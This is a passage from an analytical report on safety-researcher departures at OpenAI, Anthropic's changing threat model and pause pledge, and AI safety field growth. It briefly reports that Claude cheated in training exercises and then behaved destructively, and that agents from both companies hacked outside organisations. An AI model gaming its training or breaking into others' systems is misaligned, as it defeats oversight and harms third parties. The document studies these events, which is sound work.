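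No comparable wave of safety resignations became public at the other leading laboratories in 2024. Google DeepMind's safety team was growing, and Anthropic was hiring people who had left OpenAI. Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai resigned from Google DeepMind two years later. Reporters were watching OpenAI especially closely after the board crisis, so they may have overlooked quieter exits elsewhere. Still, the pattern counts against a general disillusionment among safety researchers, which should have caused many resignations at several laboratories at once.

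### Growth and departures compared

OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 by October 2024. With Kokotajlo's figures, these totals give a rough idea of how much of the fall in the share of staff working on long-term safety came from the company's growth and how much came from departures.

| | Long-term safety staff | All staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the growth and the departures | 30 | 770 | 3.9% |
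| After the growth, if nobody on safety had left | 30 | 1,700 | 1.8% |
| After both | 16 | 1,700 | 0.9% |

Growth alone would have reduced the share to 45% of its original level, and the departures left 53% of that. Together they reduced the share to 24% of its original level, a fall of about three-quarters. Growth contributed slightly more to the fall than the resignations that made the news.

The dates do not align exactly. Kokotajlo gave no precise date for his figure of 30, and his figure of 16 is from August, about two months before the staff total of 1,700. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI hired no new long-term safety researchers. If it had hired ten, the final share would be 1.5% instead of 0.9%.

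To keep the share at 3.9%, OpenAI would have needed about 66 long-term safety researchers by October 2024. It would have had to hire 36 if nobody had left, or 50 including replacements for those who did. Google DeepMind's entire safety team had fewer than 66 people at the time.

These percentages count jobs and don't measure what employees believed. An engineer working on ChatGPT may have feared loss of control as much as anyone on the Superalignment team. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that the AGI Readiness team was particularly worried about "concentrations of power", the second danger in OpenAI's Charter. The departures affected who could argue with the chief executive more than they affected the average opinion at the company.

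### Power and computing power

Kokotajlo attributed his own decision to leave partly to the board crisis. He had already started to think about leaving, but said the removal of three directors who focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal". He told Goldman that afterwards Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, seemed to be consolidating power, while people who thought mainly about AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized". He admitted that he could not see what was happening behind the scenes.

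OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power to the Superalignment team, but Kahn's sources said that it never specified how to calculate this, so it could have meant an equal amount each year or very little until the fourth year. The team received an ordinary quarterly budget, far below the pledge on any reading. OpenAI's researchers could request extra capacity between budgets for new projects, but the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but could not attempt its more ambitious ideas.

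Five of the sources said the team's access to computing power got worse after the board crisis. Sutskever never returned to work, and without him the team had nobody with enough influence to win it more. A sixth source said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts could be partly right, since OpenAI may have underfunded the team all along and Sutskever's absence may have removed its last chance of correcting this. The sources were anonymous and knew the same small team, so their agreement counts for less than five independent reports would. But Leike complained publicly about the same problem and dated it to "the past few months", which fits the majority's account.

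### Products and new colleagues

Commercial pressure would explain why OpenAI wanted the computing power for something else. Leike blamed "shiny products", and others gave examples. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which OpenAI unveiled the day before Leike resigned. According to NeuronFeed, Campbell testified that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it.

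Kokotajlo also saw commercial influence on research and policy. He said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what researchers could publish, which had a "chilling effect" on work about the risks of AGI. He was disappointed when the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. He said the plan as of 2022 had been to test for long-term risks, agree on voluntary responses to dangerous results, and use these as a template for legislation. He called OpenAI's position "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan.

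There is less direct evidence for dilution. Campbell came closest to describing it when she testified that people commonly talked about AGI and safety when she joined in 2021, but that OpenAI became "more like a product-focused organization". Kokotajlo made the related point that the majority at a company shapes what its members consider a reasonable view. But he put equal weight on incentives, which he thought would lead any AI company to conclude that humanity would benefit if it won the race.

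The staff who left mostly objected to decisions by leaders who had been there for years, and none said they were resigning because their new colleagues did not fear AI. This resembles the Stanford finding that staff left when a company changed its blueprint. Growth can make such a change easier by leaving the early staff outnumbered, but dilution by new hires cannot explain why nearly half of the safety specialists resigned while almost everyone else stayed.

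Hiring may have affected Brundage differently. OpenAI had brought in senior people with political experience to run parts of its policy work, and Meyer suggests that losing his economists to one of them could have finally prompted him to leave. Brundage did not mention this. The explanation is plausible for an ambitious person at a growing company, but it would apply equally to someone with no views about AGI.

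### Leaving for other reasons

Schulman and Brundage did not describe themselves as protesters. Schulman's praise for OpenAI's investment in alignment contradicts Leike's complaint from three months earlier. OpenAI may have become more generous after the public embarrassment in May, or Schulman may have wanted to part on good terms. It is more believable that he left OpenAI for personal reasons given that he left Anthropic after five months to join a start-up founded by Murati, who had resigned from OpenAI in September 2024. Kahn had named Murati among the executives involved in refusing the Superalignment team's requests for computing power. Goldman could not establish why Schulman left Anthropic, but someone trying mainly to escape leaders who neglected safety would probably not have chosen to work for Murati.

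Brundage gave several reasons for leaving and declined to rank them. He wanted time for questions that affected the whole industry, and he wanted to be less biased and be seen as less biased. He also thought he had told OpenAI's leaders most of what he believed they needed to do. Publishing had become harder because so many people now scrutinized everything OpenAI put out. Meyer describes this as OpenAI placing increasingly restrictive limits on him, which is a stronger claim than Brundage made. Brundage considered some limits reasonable and had helped write the rules, but he wrote that "the constraints have become too much".

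Brundage's post was diplomatic, and Altman was among those who commented on a draft. Brundage also encouraged others to work at OpenAI, particularly on safety, because its employees made many decisions that no regulation covered, so he probably didn't think the company was beyond help. He seems to have concluded that policy research was better done outside OpenAI, while technical safety work still needed people inside.

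When Murati and two research leaders resigned on the same day in September, Altman told staff that leadership roles at OpenAI were "relentless" and "all-consuming" (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*). Exhaustion could well explain why executives left, but it does not explain why safety researchers left at a higher rate than other staff, unless safety research was much more exhausting than launching products.

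### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI never accepted that it had abandoned safety. After Leike's criticism, Altman and Brockman thanked him and wrote that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted to tie safety more closely to the development of new capabilities, test rigorously and learn from experience. OpenAI also set up a Safety and Security Committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI security, to its board. When Goldman reported Kokotajlo's count, a spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

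In their answer, Altman and Brockman argued partly for learning from tests of real models instead of from theory. Google DeepMind's safety team later gave a similar reason for working with its product teams. But a preference for experiments over theory doesn't explain well why OpenAI turned down the Superalignment team's requests for computing power, because the team was already running experiments on language models and wanted the computing power to run more.

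None of the safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024 is on record as leaving because AI had come to seem less dangerous. Those who gave reasons either still feared advanced AI or wanted more time to work on making it go well. If new evidence had reassured OpenAI's safety researchers, some of them would likely have said so and moved to other subjects.

### Where they took the founding view

Leike joined Anthropic, as did Steven Bills, another safety researcher on Goldman's list. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $1 billion by September 2024 with about 10 employees. Like OpenAI's founders in 2015, he responded to the danger of AI by starting another laboratory, which adds to the competition those founders had feared.

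Kokotajlo chose not to work for a developer again. By 2026 he was executive director of the AI Futures Project, a research group outside the industry. Brundage planned to start or join a non-profit. He was unsure whether to accept OpenAI's offers of money, computing credits and early access to models, because they might compromise his independence. Brundage and Adler became public critics of OpenAI's safety documents. In April 2025 Adler accused the company of quietly dropping a promise to run tests on versions of its models that had been trained to be better at dangerous tasks.

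These critics could speak more freely, but they had given up access to unreleased models and internal debates. Brundage expected to lose some information about the state of the art but thought enough was public to make his case. This was probably a good trade for a policy researcher, but someone trying to stop a dangerous training run would need to know it was happening, and an outsider might not.

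By autumn 2024 only three of OpenAI's eleven founders remained, including Brockman, who was on leave. But the founding view of AI risk was still present at the company after the others left. Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, called him a mentor in his farewell message, and two years later Pachocki was publicly warning about systems with their own aims. He credited Sutskever with introducing him to deep learning, but not with making him afraid of it.

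OpenAI also hired people from elsewhere in the field who already held similar concerns. Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic, and Mikita Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, a group that studies misaligned AI. Jasmine Wang, a former OpenAI intern, returned in 2025 after leading a team at Britain's government AI safety institute. Kokotajlo's count ended too early to include such arrivals.

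Turnover among safety staff continued in 2026. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July as the company merged its safety and research organizations (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They alleged it had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

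Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, that until they were fired they had been able to disagree openly and had been encouraged to consult outside experts. They had a grievance and no obvious reason to flatter their former employer, so this is good evidence that the chilling effect Kokotajlo described in 2024 had not been total or had eased. They feared that their firing would make colleagues afraid to speak.

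The letter also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, named after Wang's term for controlling the speed of AI development. That is about 25 times as many people as Kokotajlo counted working on AGI safety in August 2024. Signing takes far less commitment than working full-time on the problem, and the events of that summer had alarmed people who may never have heard of the founders' views. Still, hundreds of employees now shared a concern that fewer than 1% of staff had been working on two years earlier.

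## Anthropic, founded by people who had left OpenAI

Seven people left OpenAI together and founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. Dario Amodei, who had helped create GPT-2, became chief executive, and his sister Daniela became president. In 2024, Jan Leike and John Schulman also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), the Amodeis said they had wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group of people who already agreed with one another. Several of the founders had worked on *scaling laws*, the finding that language models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. They expected scaling to lead to very capable AI, so they wanted to do their safety research on large models. They had already been pursuing this idea inside OpenAI, which makes Anthropic an example of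 cultural spawning. They wanted a company where every strategic decision would follow from that idea.

Other accounts put more weight on safety. Fortune (2023) reported that Amodei quit to build a more trusted model. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the founders left because they thought OpenAI took safety too lightly. The Amodeis did not criticize OpenAI in the 2022 interview. People who leave in protest probably distrust their competitors more than people who start a company to pursue a research idea do, and this distrust later became important at Anthropic.

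### Close to the frontier, but not ahead

In 2022, the founders feared AI less than Altman had in 2015. Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that the usual argument about machines escaping control had many steps but seemed "at least potentially legitimate". He doubted it was worth talking about a lot yet. He preferred to study existing models, which already had some of the worrying properties, to learn about future ones.

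One of Amodei's examples was arithmetic. As developers enlarge a language model, its overall ability to predict the next word improves smoothly. But a model with five billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion got the answer right 70 or 80% of the time. One skill can therefore change suddenly even while average performance improves smoothly. Amodei thought this might be a small-scale version of what people feared from AI near human level, and that researchers could learn from it before the stakes were high.

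This research required large models, so Anthropic had to decide how large. Amodei said its models should be "reasonably close to state of the art", but that the company should not race ahead, build models much bigger than anyone else's or stir up excitement about them. Anthropic seems to have followed this rule at first. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, so waiting probably put Anthropic at a large disadvantage.

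### The threat model in 2023 and 2026

*Core views on AI safety* is Anthropic's first full account of how it thought AI could cause a catastrophe. In this account, scaling makes AI systems as capable as people at most intellectual work, perhaps within a decade. Nobody knows how to train such systems to reliably behave well, and checking them becomes harder as they improve, just as a chess novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Rapid progress also sets off races between companies or nations, which deploy systems they have no good reason to trust. A system then causes a disaster, either by strategically pursuing dangerous goals or by making an innocent mistake when the stakes are high.

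Anthropic did not commit to a view of how likely this was, but described three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic ones, existing training methods are already nearly good enough, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's job would then be to prove this and raise the alarm. If the problem were almost that hard, Anthropic might support halting AI progress while research continued.

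A pessimistic scenario could look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. Anthropic therefore concluded that it should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had enough evidence that it was not. Taken literally, this rule is demanding, because good test results alone would not be enough to relax it.

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the same subject. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear in one country around 2027 and work ten times as fast as everyone else. A national security adviser would have five worries. The country might have hostile aims of its own. Terrorists might hire its citizens, or a dictator might use them to seize power. Even if the country were peaceful, it could put much of the world out of work, and the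 speed of change could have unforeseen effects.

Amodei's account of the first danger is more detailed than anything in the 2023 document. He rejects the claim, similar to MIRI's, that training will inevitably teach capable systems to seek power because power helps with almost any task. He thinks this wrongly assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models learn many humanlike characters from their training text, and that later training mostly selects among these. A character can still go badly wrong. For example, a model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel, or decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals. Amodei considers misalignment a real risk but denies that it is inevitable "or even probable, from first principles".

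Amodei bases this partly on an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in its training exercises but left it ways to do so. After cheating, Claude behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help them find flaws in the exercises. An explanation based only on power-seeking would not have suggested this remedy. The experiment is fairly good evidence that Anthropic changed its threat model because of what it learned, though the new version also suits the company, because Anthropic already specialized in shaping Claude's character.

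| | *Core views on AI safety* (2023) | *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When very capable AI arrives | Perhaps within a decade | Possibly within one or two years |
| How the AI itself goes wrong | It pursues dangerous goals or makes innocent mistakes | It develops one of many possible faults of character |
| Deliberate misuse | A main danger if alignment turns out to be easy | Two of the five main dangers |
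| Competition | Leads companies and nations to deploy unsafe systems | Makes safety harder, but democracies must stay ahead of autocracies |
| Halting development | Right if alignment is nearly or completely impossible | "Fundamentally untenable" |

Misuse is less of a new concern than it appears in the table. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Amodei had been warning for years about weapons as well as AI escaping human control. The table also compares a company statement with one man's essay, although many Anthropic employees commented on his drafts.

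The biggest change concerns halting development. Amodei argues that if one company stops, others will build the same thing nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stops, authoritarian countries will carry on. He would deny those countries advanced chips so that democracies can use their lead to build AI more carefully. He adds that stronger evidence of danger would justify stronger rules. But in 2023 Anthropic had a plan for what to do if it found that alignment was impossible, and the essay has no such plan.

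### From 35 employees to thousands

Anthropic had about 35 employees in March 2022 and thousands by 2026. Even if all 35 had stayed, they would make up less than 2% of a staff of 2,000. If 90% of them held the founding threat model, compared with 40% of everyone hired since, and nobody changed their mind, 40.9% of the 2,000 would hold it. If 80% of the later recruits held it, the figure would be 80.2%. As in the model of a growing group, the share of staff who hold the founding view now depends almost entirely on hiring and teaching.

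The early staff also differed over which AI risks concerned them most. Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that some identified as effective altruists, members of a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and worried especially about long-term harm from AI. Others cared more about current or near-term problems. They all wanted to reduce the risks of AI and were curious about how it works.

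Anthropic most needed engineers at the time, and it hired many people with no background in machine learning, including physicists and neuroscientists. Employees taught one another short courses on topics such as the type of network behind language models, with introductory versions for policy and operations staff. These courses covered the technology, so beliefs about risk probably spread in conversation. The whole company ate lunch together every day, which is possible with 35 people but not with thousands.

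Dario Amodei also said that agreement has a practical benefit, because people with a common purpose trust one another to use computing power well, while researchers in a divided organization fight over it. OpenAI's Superalignment team later fought for computing power within the company and lost.

More recent evidence suggests that Anthropic still selects for concern about AI, at least in some roles. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, where he came to lead a team studying how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He therefore already understood Anthropic's threat model before he joined.

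Zarkesh (2026) writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that Anthropic selects for altruistic employees and leaders. Shaya Zarkesh joined in October 2024 to train models to use computers and later led a team that built research tools. Someone who wants to help humanity may worry more about pandemics than about AI, but an altruist who becomes convinced that AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to act on it. IT之家 reports that Zarkesh called the culture a "hive mind" while he still worked there. Careful hiring or years of talking mainly to colleagues could produce that uniformity.

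In 2026 Jack Clark, one of the founders, said Anthropic was hiring more people with "lots and lots of experience" than before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work. Needing fewer recruits to produce more research may help Anthropic preserve the founding view. But experienced recruits are probably harder to persuade of that view, and a senior employee may now be quite new to Anthropic.

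### What three researchers said in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so it is unlikely that he was trying to raise the company's valuation, a motive that critics often suspect behind such warnings.

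Coxon had seen both companies from the inside. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". If he was right, the early view of AI risk had survived better at Anthropic than at OpenAI, even though both companies had grown enormously.

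The comparison has weaknesses. Coxon had moved to Anthropic because he considered it more cautious, so he expected to find a difference. He was at Anthropic during the summer when AI agents from both companies broke into other organizations' systems, and those events may have changed how people at OpenAI talked after he left. He also could not have known most of the staff at either company.

Two people still working at Anthropic supported him publicly. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade but stressed that this was his personal estimate. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.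 The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) adds that he considered the risk from current models low. This is consistent with his estimate because the larger risk comes from systems nobody has built yet.

A 10% estimate does not by itself distinguish Anthropic from other employers. Nolan notes that the typical machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years, which makes it more alarming than a similar estimate with no deadline. His use of "we" matters more than the number, because it implies that such beliefs are ordinary at Anthropic.

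Hubinger probably did not acquire his belief at Anthropic. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that Hubinger had been working on these problems for almost a decade. That is longer than Anthropic has existed, so he is an example of the company hiring people who already share the founders' view rather than teaching it to newcomers.

### Whether concern rises with seniority

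The third statement came from Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team and stressed that he was speaking for himself. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He added that many staff desperately wanted to slow down.

Dilution would produce the pattern Marks described. Suppose a company has 100 senior staff, of whom 80 joined early, and 900 junior staff, of whom 90 joined early. Suppose also that 90% of early joiners and 40% of later joiners are very worried about AI, at both ranks. Then 80% of the senior staff will be very worried, compared with 45% of the junior staff, entirely because a larger share of the senior staff joined early.

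But senior staff have not always been there long, especially now that Anthropic hires more experienced people. If the company in the example replaced senior staff with experienced outsiders until half its senior staff were recent arrivals, 65% of the senior staff would be worried and the gap would shrink to 20 points. If the gap stayed at 35 points, dilution could not fully explain it.

Senior employees may instead be more worried because they know more. They are more likely to see the results of tests on unreleased models and to know how far the company is from a solution. If so, an experienced researcher should become more worried soon after starting a senior job. Alternatively, Anthropic may promote people who already take the risk seriously, or hire them directly into senior positions, as it may have done with Carlsmith. Those people would have been more worried than their peers before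 they got the job.

Marks may also know an unusual set of senior people. A safety researcher's senior colleagues often chose the field because AI frightened them, and he might seldom discuss extinction with senior people in sales. He was also writing about AI developers in general, and at OpenAI, where most of the founders had left by 2024, early joiners could explain less of the difference between ranks.

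Amodei may be an exception to Marks's rule that concern rises with rank. Under that rule, the chief executive should sound more alarmed than Hubinger. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, by Nate Soares of MIRI (So8res, 2026), describes a television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, the closest Amodei came to an answer was to call the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". Coxon's explanation was that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private, in which case interviews with leaders understate their concern.

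To separate these explanations, a survey would have to record each person's rank, starting date and opinion on arrival. Asking people only how senior they are and how worried they are now would confirm the pattern but not explain it.

### The pledge to pause

In 2023, *Core views on AI safety* announced a plan for Anthropic to commit to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains commitments of this kind. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. According to The Straits Times, the company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious companies would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe.

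The founders were still in charge, so dilution is a poor explanation for this change. All seven still had an ownership role when the company filed to go public in October 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board.

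Under the share structure in the filing, employees' beliefs also matter more than they do at most companies. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If growth had filled Anthropic with people who did not share the founding view, those employees could now help decide a dispute between the founders and the trust.

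Anthropic's argument for the change depends on AI being dangerous, since otherwise it would hardly matter which company led, and Anthropic did not claim that AI had turned out to be less dangerous. This leaves open why Anthropic accepted the argument in 2026 but not in 2023, when it already had competitors. Amodei later defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility, but a company would also want flexibility if its old promise had become expensive to keep.

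Anthropic's position in the industry had also changed. A company's pause slows the most advanced AI only if that company is in the lead, and only until a rival overtakes it. Anthropic therefore gave up its pledge when keeping it would have done more for safety than before, at least for a few months, but would also have required a greater sacrifice. If rivals were only weeks behind, the benefit would have been small, and Anthropic's argument would be stronger.

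About two weeks before Coxon's announcement, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, which Josh Engels also joined after leaving Google DeepMind. Benton wrote that many of his colleagues at Anthropic were terrified of the systems they were building, but felt that if they stopped, less conscientious people would take their place. He thought competition led every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that luck was part of the reason Anthropic had avoided an incident as serious as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

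He concluded that belief inside the companies was not enough. An AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out, so he wanted more disclosure, minimum standards and independent assessment. He also noted that companies could break competition law by agreeing to slow down together, a problem that hiring more people who feared AI would not solve either.

### How the danger became a reason to lead

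In 2022, Anthropic treated the danger of AI as a reason to stay slightly behind the most advanced models, but by 2026 it treated that danger as a reason to be in front. Marquis and Tilcsik noted that a feature's current use may differ from the reason it arose. Here the difference is large enough that the company could not do much of what it now does if it followed what its founders said in the first year.

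According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should try to make models more capable at all. It then adopted the strategy of staying near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable and not merely acceptable. Anthropic's stock-market filing supports the last part of this account. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, without which Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals.

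Zarkesh's explanation begins with the belief that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. Anyone who believes this has an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, and can then justify weakening a safety policy that might cause it to fall behind. One of his examples is the removed pledge. In another, Anthropic decided to stop offering some business customers an arrangement under which it keeps none of their data, then reversed the decision under competitive pressure. He was increasingly disturbed by how strong a case Anthropic needed before it would risk its position.

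The argument then starts to affect what people believe about competitors. Anthropic's reason for racing depends on the others being untrustworthy, so every favourable judgement of OpenAI weakens it. Zarkesh thinks this gives the company an incentive to stay pessimistic about its rivals. Someone who took the job to help humanity also finds it painful to consider that the work may be doing harm. Zarkesh says he did not recognize how much this had distorted his own reasoning until he left and talked to people at other companies.

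This is a kind of hardening, but about other people's intentions rather than what a misaligned machine would do. Coxon noticed something similar, telling Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, though he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. The two men had worked on making models more capable, whereas most of those who left OpenAI over AI risk in 2024 were safety specialists. So concern about AI at Anthropic evidently reached beyond the safety teams, although two people are too few to show how far.

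However, distrust of rivals is not necessarily bias. OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into another company. IT之家 quotes Zarkesh as accepting that Anthropic's suspicion of OpenAI has historical reasons. To show bias, he would need to cite cases where OpenAI did something trustworthy and Anthropic refused to give it credit.

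OpenAI published measurements of how well its models predict text, which laboratories normally guard closely because they reveal how fast a company is progressing. Zarkesh saw this as an olive branch that could help companies agree on how fast to proceed. According to IT之家, he complained that Amodei gave the release one dismissive sentence in an essay. That sentence is weak evidence either way, and Zarkesh also admits that OpenAI may have favoured this measurement because an agreement based on it would suit OpenAI.

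### What Anthropic gave up

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a company can build AI responsibly and still succeed, which puts pressure on competitors to match its standards. In a reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin in October 2026, he argued that this works much better if the company setting the example is at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

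Amodei listed decisions that had been good for safety and bad for business. Anthropic backed SB 53, a California law requiring AI companies to be open about their safety practices, when such laws were politically unpopular. It delayed Mythos, one of its most capable models, and refused to sell to companies based in China. It put strong filters on its models to stop people from using them to make biological weapons. Mowshowitz accepts these decisions were costly but suspects that other considerations forced several of them.

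Calvin's own list included the removed pledge, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and Anthropic's heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei replied that the deals and the spending were ordinary business. Another of Calvin's examples bears more directly on the founding threat model. After Claude hacked outsiders during tests, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of "misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from that position, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. The explanation may have been partly correct, but Anthropic had resolved in 2023 to act as if the pessimistic scenario might be true, so it should have been slower to offer a reassuring explanation.

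The stock-market filing has a similar tone. Mowshowitz found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. This is surprising because companies usually list every danger they can think of in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits. But a prospectus also has to attract investors, so it is weak evidence of what the founders believe.

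Most of the sacrifices on Amodei's list cost Anthropic money without putting its technical lead at risk. A company can turn away Chinese customers or delay selling a model and continue its research at full speed. These decisions show that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but they aren't evidence against Zarkesh's charge that it will hardly ever risk falling behind.

The steps that Zarkesh himself credits are more relevant. Anthropic let outside evaluators work inside the company, delayed pretraining its next frontier model and moved a substantial number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety. The last two directly slow its progress, so they are the best evidence that the founders' view of AI risk can still override the wish to lead. However, OpenAI had also slowed down by then, so Anthropic had less risk of falling behind than it would have had a year earlier.

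They also contradict what Anthropic had just told investors. According to Mowshowitz, the October filing said that Anthropic would not slow frontier development alone and that the whole industry would have to take part. Within about five weeks, Anthropic announced the delay without waiting for its rivals. If they don't slow down too, its own argument from February will apply to it, that a careful company that pauses alone leaves the field to careless ones.

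## The argument over growth across the AI safety field

Stinchcombe's original argument was about whole industries, and AI safety research is now old enough to examine as one. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) dates the field's research directions by counting recorded events. Its chart shows almost no events until 2012, the first technical directions between 2015 and 2017, and newer ones such as evaluations from 2021 to 2024. The counts depend on what the compilers collected, so the order in which directions appear is more reliable than the number of events for each.

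Organizations founded in the same years also tend to work on the same things. In the dataset behind *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), all three groups that study the safety of reinforcement learning date from 2016 to 2018, all three that mainly evaluate models date from 2023, and six interpretability groups date from 2024. As with Stinchcombe's fraternities, you could often guess a group's subject from its founding date alone. But the newest groups have had little time to change, and OpenAI, one of the older ones, is classed under language models, which it can't have studied much in its first year.

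According to the *Genealogy*, research directions in AI safety rarely disappear, but are absorbed by other directions or fade into the background. An early idea can therefore persist in the field long after most people have stopped working on it, as agent foundations has.

### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy or advocacy. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400, and the two figures imply growth of 40% a year. Some of that apparent growth reflects better counting, since the new list of organizations also raised the estimates for earlier years. A curve fitted to the new list gives 21% a year for technical staff. If growth has stayed between those two rates, the field had between 1,400 and 1,700 people by December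 2026.

The count is too low in some places and too high in others. A member of one Berkeley centre replied that it had about 18 technical safety researchers, not the 10 listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing. A member of a Cambridge institute listed at 25 thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. The count also leaves out university researchers who do safety work without calling it that.

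In spring 2026, a contractor for MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, tried to count everyone in the field again. Writing as deathisbad (2026) in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research*, the contractor said it had become hard to decide who belonged. One group collected stories of people who had developed psychosis while using chatbots. Another offered Buddhist insights to AI developers, and a scholarship programme spent perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort on AI and the rest on subjects like global health. The contractor took "AI safety" to mean primarily preventing human extinction or disempowerment, and secondarily preventing the loss of freedom. A field that includes all these groups has outgrown that definition, even if its core members still hold it.

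The companies still employ few safety specialists. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) thought they might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

### Whether fast growth lowers quality

An influential memo circulated in 2022 argued against building a mass movement around AI safety. It warned that fast growth would bring in people who understood the problem less well, which would lower the quality of the work and make the field's focus less clear.

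One version of this argument is that when a group grows faster than a certain rate, newcomers don't have time to absorb what it knows and pass it on, so they learn mostly from one another. People who make this argument often mention "Eternal September", a phrase from the early internet. New students used to arrive on its discussion boards each September and learn the local customs within weeks, until commercial providers began to bring in newcomers all year round.

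The earlier model of a growing group assumed that 40% of recruits hold the founding view and that 30% of those who don't hold it adopt it each year. Under those assumptions, the long-run share of holders is 75% at 21% growth and 66% at 40% growth, so the founding view keeps a majority in both cases. But the rate of persuasion may fall as the field grows, because persuasion takes experienced people's time. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the field had too few senior researchers to supervise juniors. If that shortage cut persuasion to 10% a year, the share at 40% growth would settle at 52%.

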